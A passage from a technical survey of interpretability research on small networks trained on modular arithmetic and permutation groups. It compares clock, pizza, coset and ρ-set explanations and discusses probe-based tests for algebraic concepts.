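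Zhong and colleagues also isolated one circle in the pizza network and compared its scores with each formula. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

They then trained many networks with attention ranging from constant to fully learned. The pizza method was more common when attention was nearly constant and the clock method when it was nearly fully learned, with a fairly sharp change between them. In wider networks, the change came closer to fully learned attention. Some networks seemed to use both methods, each for different circles.

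### How common are the circles?

*Beyond Neural Collapse* calls circular embeddings a "robust empirical regularity" and lists seven studies that found them. But only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to 100% accuracy met their criterion for circular embeddings. With two to four layers, 6% to 12% did. Plots of the other models' embeddings showed lines or looping curves.

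McCracken and colleagues attribute many of these curves to how researchers plot the embeddings. The usual plot shows two of the directions in which the embeddings vary most. If both directions belong to the same frequency, the numbers form a circle. If one belongs to frequency 35 and the other to frequency 8, the numbers form a tangled curve, although each frequency has a circle in another plane.

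This doesn't fully explain the 34%, because Zhong and colleagues' criterion requires each of the first four directions to be a nearly pure wave but allows their frequencies to differ. Two circles of the same size could fail this test, because the embeddings would vary equally in all of the circles' four directions and the standard method could return any mixture of them. This may be common, since the simulation in *The Geometry of Grokking* produced circles of equal size. Fourier analysis of the whole table would still find both frequencies. The 34% therefore probably underestimates how many networks contain circles, but nobody has published a corrected figure.

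### One description for both methods

McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of one general method, which they compare to the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

A wave of frequency 13 repeats every 7 numbers when the modulus is 91, so it gives the remainder on division by 7. The numbers with the same remainder form a coset. If the modulus is prime, no frequency divides it and there are no such cosets, but a wave can still narrow down the answer. In the table of scores for 5 + 4, the positive scores are:

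- for k = 1, the answers 1, 2 and 3
- for k = 2, the answers 2, 5 and 6
- for k = 3, the answers 0, 2 and 4

Only 2 is in all three sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets and the whole method the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

Their evidence comes from networks with many designs and training settings. They found that most neurons in the first layer respond to a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b* of the same frequency. When they replaced neurons with fitted waves, the networks kept 100% accuracy over a wide range of settings. To fit neurons in the deeper layers of transformers, they also needed waves in *a* + *b*.

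But this unification is partly a matter of definition. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every sinusoidal function meets their definition of an approximate coset, so any network built from such functions will fit the description. The description captures what clocks and pizzas have in common, but they still combine the embeddings differently.

In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that difference. They examined hundreds of networks, along with the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In the released network, the inputs to a group of neurons with the same frequency formed a disc, as in a pizza network. They conclude that the pure clock "does not occur naturally in practice" and that attention only adds a weak form of multiplication.

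They also found that neither of Zhong and colleagues' measurements always separates the two designs. As groups, though, networks with constant and learned attention still differed strongly in gradient symmetricity. The two kinds of network are probably more alike than their names suggest, but not identical. Either way, finding circles in the embedding table isn't enough to determine how the later layers use them.

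### Multiplication with a prime modulus

Multiplication modulo a prime is addition in disguise, provided we leave out zero. Modulo 7, every other number is a power of 3:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 3 by 6, we can add their exponents, 1 and 3, and look up the number with exponent 4, which is 4. Ordinary multiplication agrees, since 18 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. The exponents add modulo 6, so the six numbers form a six-hour clock in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. A number's exponent is called its discrete logarithm.

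Researchers who looked for waves in networks trained on multiplication had found all the frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) shows that they had put the numbers in the wrong order. Nguyen trained the same kind of transformer as Nanda and colleagues, but on multiplication modulo 113. No frequency stood out with the embeddings in the usual order, but four did (2, 8, 47 and 56) when Nguyen sorted them by discrete logarithm. In the sorted order, 496 of the 512 neurons responded mainly to a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order.

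Three of the four frequencies give circles. The exponents run from 0 to 111, so the fourth wave, with frequency 56, alternates between +1 and −1. It separates numbers with even exponents, which are the perfect squares modulo 113, from those with odd exponents. The squares form a subgroup, so the table also contains a part of the group's structure that isn't a circle.

Nguyen didn't remove any frequencies to test whether the network depends on them. But Power and colleagues had already explained why multiplication should work like addition. When token names carry no information about the numbers, multiplying modulo p and adding modulo p − 1 are the same task with the tokens renamed, and nothing distinguishes them for a network that starts from random embeddings. Any other result would therefore have been very surprising. The earlier failures to see the pattern are a warning that a researcher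 who doesn't know about discrete logarithms could look at the same embeddings and conclude that they have no structure.

### When multiplication is not a group

If the modulus isn't prime, some non-zero numbers have no inverse. Modulo 15, for example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 are both 12, so we can't undo multiplication by 3. The numbers no longer form a group under multiplication, and a single clock can't represent them all.

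In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to multiply modulo 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11. They sorted the numbers into classes by their greatest common divisor with 165. When no prime divides the modulus twice, each class is a group under multiplication with its own identity. Modulo 6, for instance, the classes are {1, 5}, {2, 4}, {3} and {0}. The identity of {2, 4} is 4, because 2 × 4 = 8 ≡ 2 and 4 × 4 = 16 ≡ 4.

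Modulo 165 there are eight classes. Chen and colleagues found that the embeddings of each class occupied fewer dimensions than those of random sets of numbers of the same size. Within the larger classes, a few frequencies were again much stronger than the rest:

| Common divisor with 165 | Numbers in class | Main frequencies | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 8 of 79 | 97.0% |
| 3 | 40 | 7 of 39 | 96.8% |
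| 5 | 20 | 5 of 19 | 95.0% |
| 15 | 10 | 4 of 9 | 94.3% |
| 11 | 8 | 4 of 7 | 99.1% |

The first two rows are the most convincing. If all the frequencies were equally strong, 8 out of 79 would account for only about 10% of the variation. In the last row, 4 out of 7 would already account for 57%.

Chen and colleagues propose that the network first identifies the class of the product, then finds the answer within that class much as it would in an ordinary group. One attention head's pattern followed the boundaries between classes, which fits the first step. For the second, they predicted the network's scores from the main frequencies, using a formula that explained 71% to 99% of the variation, depending on the class. The formula did worst when neither number being multiplied shared a factor with 165, so something else must contribute to the scores there, although these numbers form a true group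 and the existing theory should apply to them directly. Chen and colleagues describe all this evidence as "only correlational" and plan to test it with ablations.

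## Do networks trained on non-commutative groups learn the groups' representations?

Permutations of three or more objects don't always commute, so some of their irreducible representations are matrices instead of the single complex numbers that a network can store as positions on circles. If a network that composes permutations works like one that adds, its embeddings should contain the entries of these matrices.

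Researchers have disagreed about whether networks learn these representations, even when the networks are nearly identical. Most of the work uses S₅, the group of 120 permutations of five objects, which has 14,400 products to learn. Each permutation has its own token, and the network has separate embedding tables for the left and right factors because their order matters. Each neuron in the single hidden layer adds a number that depends on the left permutation to one that depends on the right, then applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An output table converts the results into a score for each of the 120 possible answers.

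### Composing permutations by multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that these networks work in three steps. The embeddings supply the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), the neurons multiply them to get ρ(ab), and the output table gives each answer c the score

trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹) = trace of ρ(abc⁻¹)

If c = ab, then abc⁻¹ is the identity and its matrix has only ones on the diagonal. We can choose all the matrices to be rotations or reflections, whose diagonal entries never exceed 1, so no other answer can score higher.

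The permutations of three objects show how this works. Let a and b be two different swaps, which the triangle representation turns into two reflections of the plane. With the rows of each matrix separated by a semicolon, they could be

ρ(a) = (1, 0; 0, −1) and ρ(b) = (−0.50, 0.87; 0.87, 0.50)

Their product is (−0.50, 0.87; −0.87, −0.50), which rotates the plane by 120 degrees and represents one of the two cyclic shifts. Multiplying in the other order gives the opposite rotation. In this representation the identity has trace 2, a swap has trace 0 and a cyclic shift has trace −1. The scores are therefore:

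| Answer c | abc⁻¹ | Triangle score | Sign score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct shift | Identity | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| The identity or the other shift | A cyclic shift | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Any of the three swaps | A swap | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The triangle representation is enough to find the right answer. The sign representation can't do this alone, because it gives the right answer and two others the same score, but adding it increases the right answer's lead from 2 to 3. Using several representations helps for the same reason that using several frequencies helps in modular addition. There, the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), so the method Nanda and colleagues found is a special case of this one.

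### Four lines of evidence

Chughtai and colleagues looked for these steps in a network with 128 neurons trained on S₅. Besides the trivial representation, S₅ has six irreducible representations: the sign, two of dimension four, two of dimension five and one of dimension six. The "standard" representation, the four-dimensional counterpart of the triangle, shuffles five coordinates that sum to zero.

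Chughtai and colleagues found their first evidence in the scores, which had a correlation of 0.77 with the traces of the standard representation, 0.51 with those of the sign representation and zero with the rest. The standard and sign traces together explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. Keeping only this part of the scores reduced the loss by 70%.

The 120 vectors in each input embedding table varied in only 17 of 120 possible independent directions. This matches the number of matrix entries in the standard representation (4 × 4 = 16) plus the single entry in the sign representation. These entries accounted for almost all the variation in the input tables and about 94% in the output table.

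The neurons also divided neatly, with 119 for the standard representation, seven for the sign and two that never fired. From the neurons' outputs, Chughtai and colleagues recovered the matrices ρ(ab) almost exactly. This is limited evidence of matrix multiplication, because they used only the part of the outputs made up of mixtures of ρ(ab)'s entries, where an exact match requires only that the neurons contain enough different mixtures. That part accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in the standard neurons, compared with 76.7% for ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately.

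Small as it was, the network depended on it. Guessing at random gives a loss of 4.79, and their ablations gave these results:

| Change to the neurons' outputs | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0000024 |
| Remove ρ(ab) for the standard representation | 7.55 |
| Remove ρ(ab) for the sign representation | 0.0009 |
| Replace the outputs with the entries of ρ(ab) | 0.0000007 |

Removing the parts that depended on ρ(a) or ρ(b) alone made no difference. These results show that the network needs information about the product in this form, but not how the neurons compute it. Adding two numbers and applying ReLU is not an obvious way to multiply matrices.

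Chughtai and colleagues found similar results for seven groups, in both this design and transformers, with four random starts for each. But the networks learned different representations in different runs. In 50 runs on S₅, the sign representation and the four-dimensional standard representation were the most common, the other four-dimensional one and the two five-dimensional ones appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. The researchers concluded that the general method is universal but that its details in any one network are partly arbitrary. They were puzzled that networks learned the standard representation more often than the other four-dimensional one, which performs better for weights of the same total size.

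### Cosets instead of matrices

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiments on S₅ and S₆ but found no evidence that the networks stored or multiplied matrices, except for the sign representation. They argued that each neuron instead detects whether the product belongs to a particular coset, the set obtained by multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed element.

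Suppose five objects are in places 1 to 5, and ab means applying b first and then a. One neuron can help to determine whether ab moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The permutation b moves it to some place j, so the answer is yes exactly when a moves the object in place j to place 1. In an example from Stander and colleagues, the neuron adds these two values:

| Place j | Left value if a moves j to 1 | Right value if b moves 5 to j |
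|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

If b moves 5 to 2 and a moves 2 to 1, the values are 2 and −2, which sum to zero. If a moves 4 to 1 instead, the values are −2 and −2, which sum to −4. The sum is zero only when both values come from the same row.

ReLU discards some of this information because it also turns −4 into zero. A second neuron with all the signs reversed can recover it. When either neuron fires, the product doesn't move 5 to 1, and the output table can lower the scores of the 24 permutations that do. Knowing whether the product moves the first place to the second, for each of the 25 pairs of places, is enough to identify the permutation.

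The left value depends on a coset of the subgroup that keeps place 1 fixed, and the right value on a coset of the subgroup that keeps place 5 fixed. These subgroups are conjugate, because swapping the labels 1 and 5 turns one into the other. They share a coset, the permutations that move 5 to 1. The networks also used other subgroups, including one with 20 elements.

To find such neurons, Stander and colleagues calculated the variance of a neuron's left or right value within each coset of a subgroup, then divided the sum of these variances by the neuron's total variance. The ratio is zero when the value is constant on every coset. They tried all 156 subgroups of S₅ and all 1,455 of S₆ on 228 networks. More than 99.2% of neurons had a ratio below 1 for some subgroup, and for the vast majority it was below one in a million. Removing the neurons that didn't fit left accuracy unchanged in 126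 of the 128 S₅ networks and lowered it to 99% and 98% in the other two.

They also explained why the scores correlate with traces. In the triangle representation, the traces 2, 0 and −1 are each one less than the number of objects that abc⁻¹ leaves in place (3, 1 and 0). That number is also how many objects c and ab send to the same place. A network that counts these objects will therefore produce the same scores as one that calculates traces, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the answer. The correlation therefore doesn't show which method the network uses.

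Their most specific argument against the matrix account was based on the output table. The output weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81. The average was about zero for neurons that used different cosets of conjugate subgroups, even though these neurons often belonged to the same representation. If the representation were the basic unit of the computation, there would be no obvious reason for its neurons to divide by coset.

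### Tests that also succeed where there are no cosets

Stander and colleagues altered their networks to test predictions of the coset account, and all the predictions were correct. Swapping the left and right embeddings would ruin the answers, because the two tables describe different cosets. Reversing the signs of both would do no harm, because values that cancelled before would still cancel, but reversing only one would ruin the answers. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value would help, because a neuron would then output zero only when its two values cancel. Random noise that is positive on average would do more harm than noise that is negative on average, because it makes neurons fire when they should output zero.

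Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, ran the same tests on networks that add on a 53-hour clock. Since 53 is prime, the clock has no subgroups except itself and the identity, so these networks can't be using the coset method. The tests still gave the same pattern of results:

| Change | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on the 53-hour clock |
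|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse one sign | 0% | 0% |
| Use the absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The absolute value had seemed the strongest evidence for cosets, since the matrix account didn't predict it. Wu and colleagues give a more general explanation. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and in these networks the x/2 parts cancel when the network sums its neurons. Replacing ReLU with |x| therefore doubles the useful part of every score, which lowers the loss of any network that already gets nearly all the answers right.

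So these tests could have refuted the coset account, but passing them is only weak evidence for it, because an intervention supports one method only if other plausible methods would respond to it differently.

### Sets of vectors that the group permutes

Wu and colleagues found a structure that both earlier teams had missed. They call it a ρ-set, meaning a set of vectors that a representation ρ permutes. For example, the corners of an equilateral triangle form a ρ-set of the triangle representation, because its matrices move the corners to one another. In the weights, they found the four corners of a tetrahedron for networks trained on S₄ and the twelve corners of an icosahedron for networks trained on A₅, the group of 60 even permutations of five objects. The standard representation of S₅ has a ρ-set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

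The network has a neuron for every pair of corners v and w, or several neurons that share the job. All of them also use the same fixed vector u. Apart from scaling, the neuron for v and w has these weights:

| Part of the neuron | Value |
|---|---|
| Left input | v · ρ(a)u |
| Right input | −u · ρ(b)w |
| Output for answer c | −v · ρ(c)w |

Adding the contributions of all the pairs gives the score of c. Because the matrices only rearrange the corners, we can relabel them and write the score as

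−Σ (v · ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)w) × ReLU(u · v − u · w)

The three permutations now appear only in the combination a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity when c = ab. The correct answer therefore gets the same score for every pair of inputs.

We can work this out for the triangle. Choose u so that u · v is 1, 0 and −1 for the three corners, and think of these numbers as their heights. The formula then simplifies to 2 minus 1.5 times the total climb, which adds up how far each corner rises when a⁻¹cb⁻¹ rearranges them:

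| Effect of a⁻¹cb⁻¹ | Total climb | Score | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves all corners in place | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Swaps the middle corner with either of the others | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Swaps the highest and lowest corners | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Shifts all three corners | 2 | −1 | −1 |

Only the identity involves no climbing, so the right answer scores highest. But the scores aren't exactly the traces, so this method isn't just matrix multiplication followed by a trace. In this example, the traces explain 80% of the variation in the scores. Keeping only the part that matches the traces raises the right answer's lead from 1.5 to 2. This may be why Chughtai and colleagues could explain only about 85% of the scores on S₅ with traces, and why the loss fell when they discarded the rest.

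The sign representation needs no such set of pairs. If s and t are the signs of two permutations, each 1 or −1, their product is 1 − |s − t|. Two neurons can calculate |s − t| as ReLU(s − t) + ReLU(t − s). This is why both earlier teams found real multiplication in the sign representation.

### Why the same weights support both readings

A neuron's left value, v · ρ(a)u, is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(a), as the representation account requires. It also depends on a only through the corner to which a⁻¹ moves v. A tetrahedron has four corners, and six of the 24 permutations a give each one. These four sets of six are the cosets of the subgroup that fixes v, as the coset account requires. The same holds for the right value, with w in place of v. The subgroups that fix v and w are conjugate because the group can move either corner to the other.

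Wu and colleagues prove that if a function on a group is a weighted sum of one irreducible representation's entries and is constant on the cosets of a suitable subgroup, it must come from a ρ-set. Neither property is enough alone. The trace of the standard representation is a sum of matrix entries, but it reaches its maximum only at the identity, so it isn't constant on cosets. A function that is constant on cosets can mix several representations. For example, one that is 1 on a subgroup and 0 elsewhere always includes some of the trivial representation.

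Both earlier teams had therefore described the individual neurons correctly but hadn't explained how they fit together. The matrix multiplication account explains the answers only if ReLU somehow multiplies. The coset account requires a neuron's two values to cancel for the correct pairs but doesn't otherwise determine them. In the worked example, the neuron's left values could be 4 and 3.99 instead of 4 and 2, with the right values changed to match. The values would still cancel for the correct pairs, but the neuron would barely react to products that should make it fire.

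### Turning an explanation into a proof

To measure how complete each account was, Wu and colleagues used it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. The simplest proof of accuracy is to try all 14,400 products, which requires no understanding of the network. A good explanation should make a shorter proof possible, in these steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
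2. Calculate its margin, the amount by which the right answer's score exceeds every other score.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count a product as proved if the margin is larger than this difference.

Under the ρ-set formula, the idealised scores depend only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, so the margin is the same for every product and the second step requires checking only one. For a group with n elements, the whole proof takes time proportional to n², compared with n³ for trying every product.

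The program doesn't take the explanation on trust. If the explanation is wrong, the idealised network will differ greatly from the real one and the program will prove little or nothing. Across 100 networks trained on S₅, the results were:

| Method | Average accuracy proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every product | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| ρ-sets, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| ρ-sets, the 55 networks that fit the account | 91.7% | Not reported separately |
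| Cosets | 0% | Not reported |

The average is 50.4% because the program proved an accuracy near 100% for roughly half the networks and proved nothing for the rest. Wu and colleagues found that in many of the failures the vector u varied from neuron to neuron or some pairs of corners were missing. Networks with a varying u also tended to have a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at a poorer solution.

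The 0% for cosets doesn't prove the coset account is false. To turn it into a program, Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst about everything it left open, and they acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been too pessimistic. They couldn't obtain a useful bound from the matrix account either. So although a high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, a low one may only mean that nobody has found a good way to use it. By this measure, Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their S₅ networks.

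### Nine neurons that looked like a 3×3 matrix

The number of active neurons can be misleading evidence for a representation. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) trained a network on S₄. They assigned each neuron a position and penalized longer connections more heavily, so that training would remove most connections. The network reached 100% accuracy with only nine active neurons in its embeddings. S₄ has a faithful representation by 3×3 matrices, meaning that different permutations have different matrices. At first, the nine neurons seemed to match the nine entries of such a matrix exactly.

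Liu and colleagues tested this by finding the linear transformation that best mapped the nine matrix entries to the nine embedding values across all 24 permutations. They measured the squared error as a share of the embeddings' total squared size, so 0 would be a perfect match. The lowest error was 0.56, the same from 100 random starting points, so the embedding was not a linear image of the representation.

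The neurons looked more like detectors of subgroups and cosets. One gave the sign of the permutation, and each of the others was close to 1 or −1 for some permutations and zero for the rest.

Liu and colleagues concluded that the embedding must involve some nonlinearity, but their test result doesn't imply this. The entries of different irreducible representations are linearly independent, so no weighted sum of the 3×3 entries can produce the sign, and the sign neuron alone ruled out a perfect match. Any embedding of a finite group is a linear function of all its irreducible representations taken together, so the result shows only that this one draws on more than the representation they tested. They also suggest that the network combined several representations to get more zeros than any single one allows. The penalty on connections favored zeros, so training without it might produce a different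 embedding.

### Why training selects irreducible representations

None of this explains why a network trained only on a multiplication table should organise its weights by representation. Wu and colleagues cite an early theoretical answer from Morwani and colleagues in 2024, which covers networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU. Among such networks with weights of a fixed size, the one with the largest margin must have the features that Chughtai's team observed. The result doesn't describe how training reaches that solution.

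He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, study how the networks train. They also use neurons that square their input, since (s + t)² contains the product 2st. They prove that, for any finite group and almost any random start, each neuron ends up with a single non-trivial irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate if that is different. The neuron's weights also take a simple form, which for real representations is v · ρ(g)u, with a single pair of vectors instead of a full matrix of coefficients. Wu and colleagues had found the same form in their trained networks.

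The cause is a competition within each neuron. The part of the left weights that belongs to a representation grows in proportion to the matching parts of the right weights and the output weights, and likewise for the other two. A strong representation therefore strengthens itself, while a limit on the total size of the weights forces the others to shrink. In a simplified case with two one-dimensional representations, each equally strong in all three sets of weights, their strengths x₁ and x₂ change at the rate

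dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(xᵢ − x₁³ − x₂³)

If they start at 0.8 and 0.6, the bracket is 0.072 for the first and −0.128 for the second. The first grows and the second shrinks, which widens the gap further.

This theorem has several restrictions. He and colleagues train on every possible product, so it doesn't address how a network generalises to products it hasn't seen. They keep the scores small at first and replace the loss with an approximation that is accurate only while the scores are small. The approximation stays close to real training for any fixed length of time if the scores start small enough, but the theorem describes where the approximate process ends up after unlimited time. They then freeze the directions of the weights and train only their scale. Their proof that a very wide network will get every answer right covers only commutative groups, and they rely on experiments for other groups.

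The theorem also explains only part of what Wu and colleagues found. It gives each neuron a representation and a pair of vectors but doesn't require those vectors to be the corners of a ρ-set, so the neuron's values need not be constant on cosets.

### Which representations a network learns

Marchetti and colleagues study a more general task, in which the network must give the product of a sequence of k elements. They prove that a network with one hidden layer learns the irreducible representations one at a time. They assume that the weights start extremely close to zero, that the neurons apply a polynomial of degree k, and that training minimises squared error over all possible sequences. They also assume that once neurons have settled on a representation, those neurons keep it while reducing the error. They observed this in experiments but didn't prove it.

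The order depends on how the input vectors encode the group. At each stage, the next representation is the one with the largest value of

sᵏ⁺¹ / (Cn)^((k − 1)/2)

Here n is the representation's dimension, s measures how strongly the representation is present in the encoding, and C is 1 for a real representation and 2 otherwise. With one-hot inputs, s is the same for all representations, so small ones come first. A real one-dimensional representation has only twice the value of a four-dimensional one for products of two elements, but 16 times the value for products of five. Marchetti and colleagues suggest that the order was hard to see in earlier experiments because those experiments used only products of two elements.

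In He and colleagues' experiments on S₄, more neurons ended up with the higher-dimensional representations. A three-dimensional representation has nine matrix entries and the sign representation has one, so random initial weights usually contain more of the three-dimensional one, which gives it an advantage in the competition. Marchetti and colleagues seem to find the opposite preference, but they predict which representation the network learns first when its weights start near zero, not how many neurons end up with each one.

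The S₅ network that Chughtai and colleagues studied fits both patterns. It learned the sign representation after about 250 passes through the training data and the standard representation after about 50,000, but ended training with seven neurons for the sign and 119 for the standard.

Unlike dimension, ρ-sets can explain why networks learn the standard representation more often than the other four-dimensional one. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other. A complete circuit needs one neuron for each pair of vectors, so it takes 25 of the 128 available neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other. Wu and colleagues found that the size of the smallest ρ-set correctly ranks all the representations of S₅ by how often networks learn them.

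## Which algebraic concepts can be read out of a trained network, and which cannot?

Working out the whole algorithm of even a 128-neuron network takes a lot of work. In a less laborious approach, Kvinge and colleagues tested whether trained networks showed signs of three basic concepts of group theory (commutativity, the identity element and subgroups), without working out how the networks compute their answers. They were interested because, if a network trained on one narrow problem also learns other mathematics, researchers might be able to extract it.

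Small transformers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, networks without attention) were trained on three families of groups: cyclic groups (clock arithmetic) of various sizes, groups of permutations such as S₅, and dihedral groups. The dihedral group D₃₀ consists of the 30 rotations and 30 reflections of a regular 30-sided polygon. The training data did not label any element as the identity or as a member of a subgroup.

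### Commutativity

A network that treats order as irrelevant should give the same answer to 30 + 45 as to 45 + 30, even when that answer is wrong. Kvinge and colleagues measure this with symmetric consistency, the share of such pairs in the test set for which

f(a, b) = f(b, a)

where f is the network's answer. Because even a look-up table with perfect accuracy scores 1, they also measure equal value consistency, which is how often the network gives the same answer to different sums with the same value, such as 30 + 45 and 70 + 5. A network that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would give matching answers to at least 64% of pairs of either kind. Accuracy alone can't explain a symmetric consistency well above the equal value consistency.

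Kvinge and colleagues plotted equal value consistency and symmetric consistency for five transformers trained on addition modulo 100. Both measures were high at first because the networks gave the same wrong answer to almost everything. Both then fell before rising again to nearly 1. Equal value consistency fell much further, and symmetric consistency recovered faster. Kvinge and colleagues think the networks may have a separate mechanism for recognizing sums whose terms have been swapped.

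A harder version of the experiment removed one number from the training data altogether and compared the network's answers on sums that included it. Symmetric consistency fell and never recovered, but it stayed above 1%, the rate at which two independent guesses among 100 answers would match. Exceeding that rate is weak evidence that the network learned the symmetry, because a network's answers to inputs it wasn't trained on are rarely spread evenly over all the possible answers. A network that chose at random among only ten of them would match itself 10% of the time.

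Their third measure, symmetric representational similarity, is the average cosine similarity between the hidden vectors for a + b and b + a at a given layer. It was higher than the average for other pairs of sums with equal value.

Kvinge and colleagues call each of these tests relatively weak evidence and describe the networks' notion of commutativity as "not robust". The transformer results also have a simpler possible explanation. The sums 30 + 45 and 45 + 30 contain the same two tokens, while 30 + 45 and 70 + 5 share none. As they acknowledge, a transformer starts from the same embeddings in either order, apart from the vectors that mark position. A network that adds the two embeddings, like the pizza networks with constant attention, gives the same answer in both orders, even for a number that was not in its training data.

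MLPs lack this advantage because they have separate input weights for the left and right numbers. Kvinge and colleagues report that MLPs also seem to learn some commutativity, but they publish curves only for transformers.

Kvinge and colleagues report these tests only for clocks. A non-commutative group would be a useful comparison. In S₅, only 840 of the 14,400 ordered pairs (5.8%) have the same product in both orders. If half-trained transformers on S₅ gave the same answer for both orders much more often than that, the clock result would probably be due more to the design of transformers than to anything they learned about clocks.

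### The identity element

On a 100-hour clock, 199 of the 10,000 sums include 0, the identity element, and anyone who notices that adding 0 changes nothing can answer all of them. Kvinge and colleagues looked for a moment in training when accuracy on such cases jumped ahead of overall accuracy, but found none in any of their experiments. They also withheld some elements from training and asked the networks to combine each one with the identity, which no network could do reliably.

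In a network that adds by adding angles, 0 is at angle zero on every circle, so adding it leaves the other angle unchanged. The general method already covers the identity, so there is no separate rule to learn and no reason to expect a separate jump. The first result therefore doesn't show that the networks handle the identity badly.

The training data could hardly teach the networks to pass the second test. A person who sees an unfamiliar symbol combined with the identity can copy the symbol, but these networks have separate input and output labels for each element, and no training example connects the withheld element's input label to its output label.

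Kvinge and colleagues leave open whether the networks lack the concept of an identity or the tests fail to detect it. They couldn't think of a pattern in the hidden vectors that would mark an element as the identity. They also suggest that networks are more likely to learn a concept that simplifies many cases. The identity affects only about 2% of the sums on this clock, whereas commutativity affects nearly all of them.

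*Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (Chang, Lin and Wu, 2024) reports that its models passed an easier test. In one example, the training data included 5 + 2 + 5 + 2 + 3 = 3 on a seven-hour clock, and the test inserted a 0 somewhere in that sum. The training data also included other sums with a 0 inserted, so the models only had to extend a familiar pattern to a new sum. Chang and colleagues also used an invented operation with randomly chosen answers to prevent the models from relying on arithmetic.

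### Subgroups

Accuracy on pairs of elements from a subgroup also stayed close to overall accuracy throughout training. Linear probes on the hidden vectors gave a more positive result. Kvinge and colleagues trained these probes to predict whether both elements of an input pair belonged to a given subgroup.

In an MLP, only probes on the later layers are informative, because the one-hot input already lets a probe pick out the members of any set. In the transformers, the probe reads the vector for the equals sign, which starts out the same for every input, so any information about the two elements has to reach it through attention.

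The probe's raw accuracy can also be misleading. Half of the permutations in S₅ are even, so both elements are even in a quarter of all pairs. If every pair is equally common, a probe that always answers "no" is right 75% of the time. For a 20-element subgroup of the 100-hour clock, it would be right 96% of the time. Kvinge and colleagues therefore trained other probes on random subsets the same size as the subgroup, for which always answering "no" is equally accurate.

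The subgroups tested were those of 50 and 20 elements on the 100-hour clock, the rotations in D₃₀ and D₅₀, and the alternating subgroup of S₅ (its 60 even permutations). The probes were generally much more accurate for these subgroups than for the random subsets, especially in later layers.

A probe could use the signs of permutations to do this for S₅. Let s and t be the signs of the two inputs, 1 for even and −1 for odd. If the hidden vector contains both signs, a probe can add them and check whether the total exceeds 1, because s + t is 2 when both permutations are even and 0 or −2 otherwise. A random set of 60 permutations has no such shortcut.

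The same total also identifies the pairs in which both permutations are odd. The odd permutations are not a subgroup, because the product of two of them is even, but a probe for them should work just as well. The result is evidence that the network separates the two cosets of the alternating subgroup, which fits the coset circuits that other researchers found in networks of this kind. It doesn't show that the network encodes which coset is a subgroup. Probing for the reflections in D₃₀ would also test this, since they are half of the group but not a subgroup.

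### Equally accurate networks can differ inside

In some networks that predicted the group operation accurately, the subgroup probes did little better than guessing. The transformers trained on S₅ varied so much between random starts that Kvinge and colleagues thought averaging across them would not be useful.

The probes could detect the alternating subgroup when a transformer took more than 100 passes through the training data to converge, but not when it took 20 to 50. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that slower training, as in grokking, leads to cleaner solutions that contain more algebraic structure. They observed this trend but didn't test it by changing the speed of training while keeping everything else the same.

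The networks may also have learned different representations, as Chughtai and colleagues' networks did in different runs on S₅. A network that solved S₅ with the standard representation alone would not need to store signs, although its nonlinear layers might still make them readable. Similarly, a network trained on the 100-hour clock might not use the wave of frequency 50, the only one that alternates between even and odd numbers. Measuring which representations each network had learned would show whether this explains the failed probes.

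Kvinge and colleagues recommend training many networks with different settings and random starts, even after some have succeeded. Koay and colleagues used only one trained model in their analysis of conjugation.

### What a probe can learn by itself

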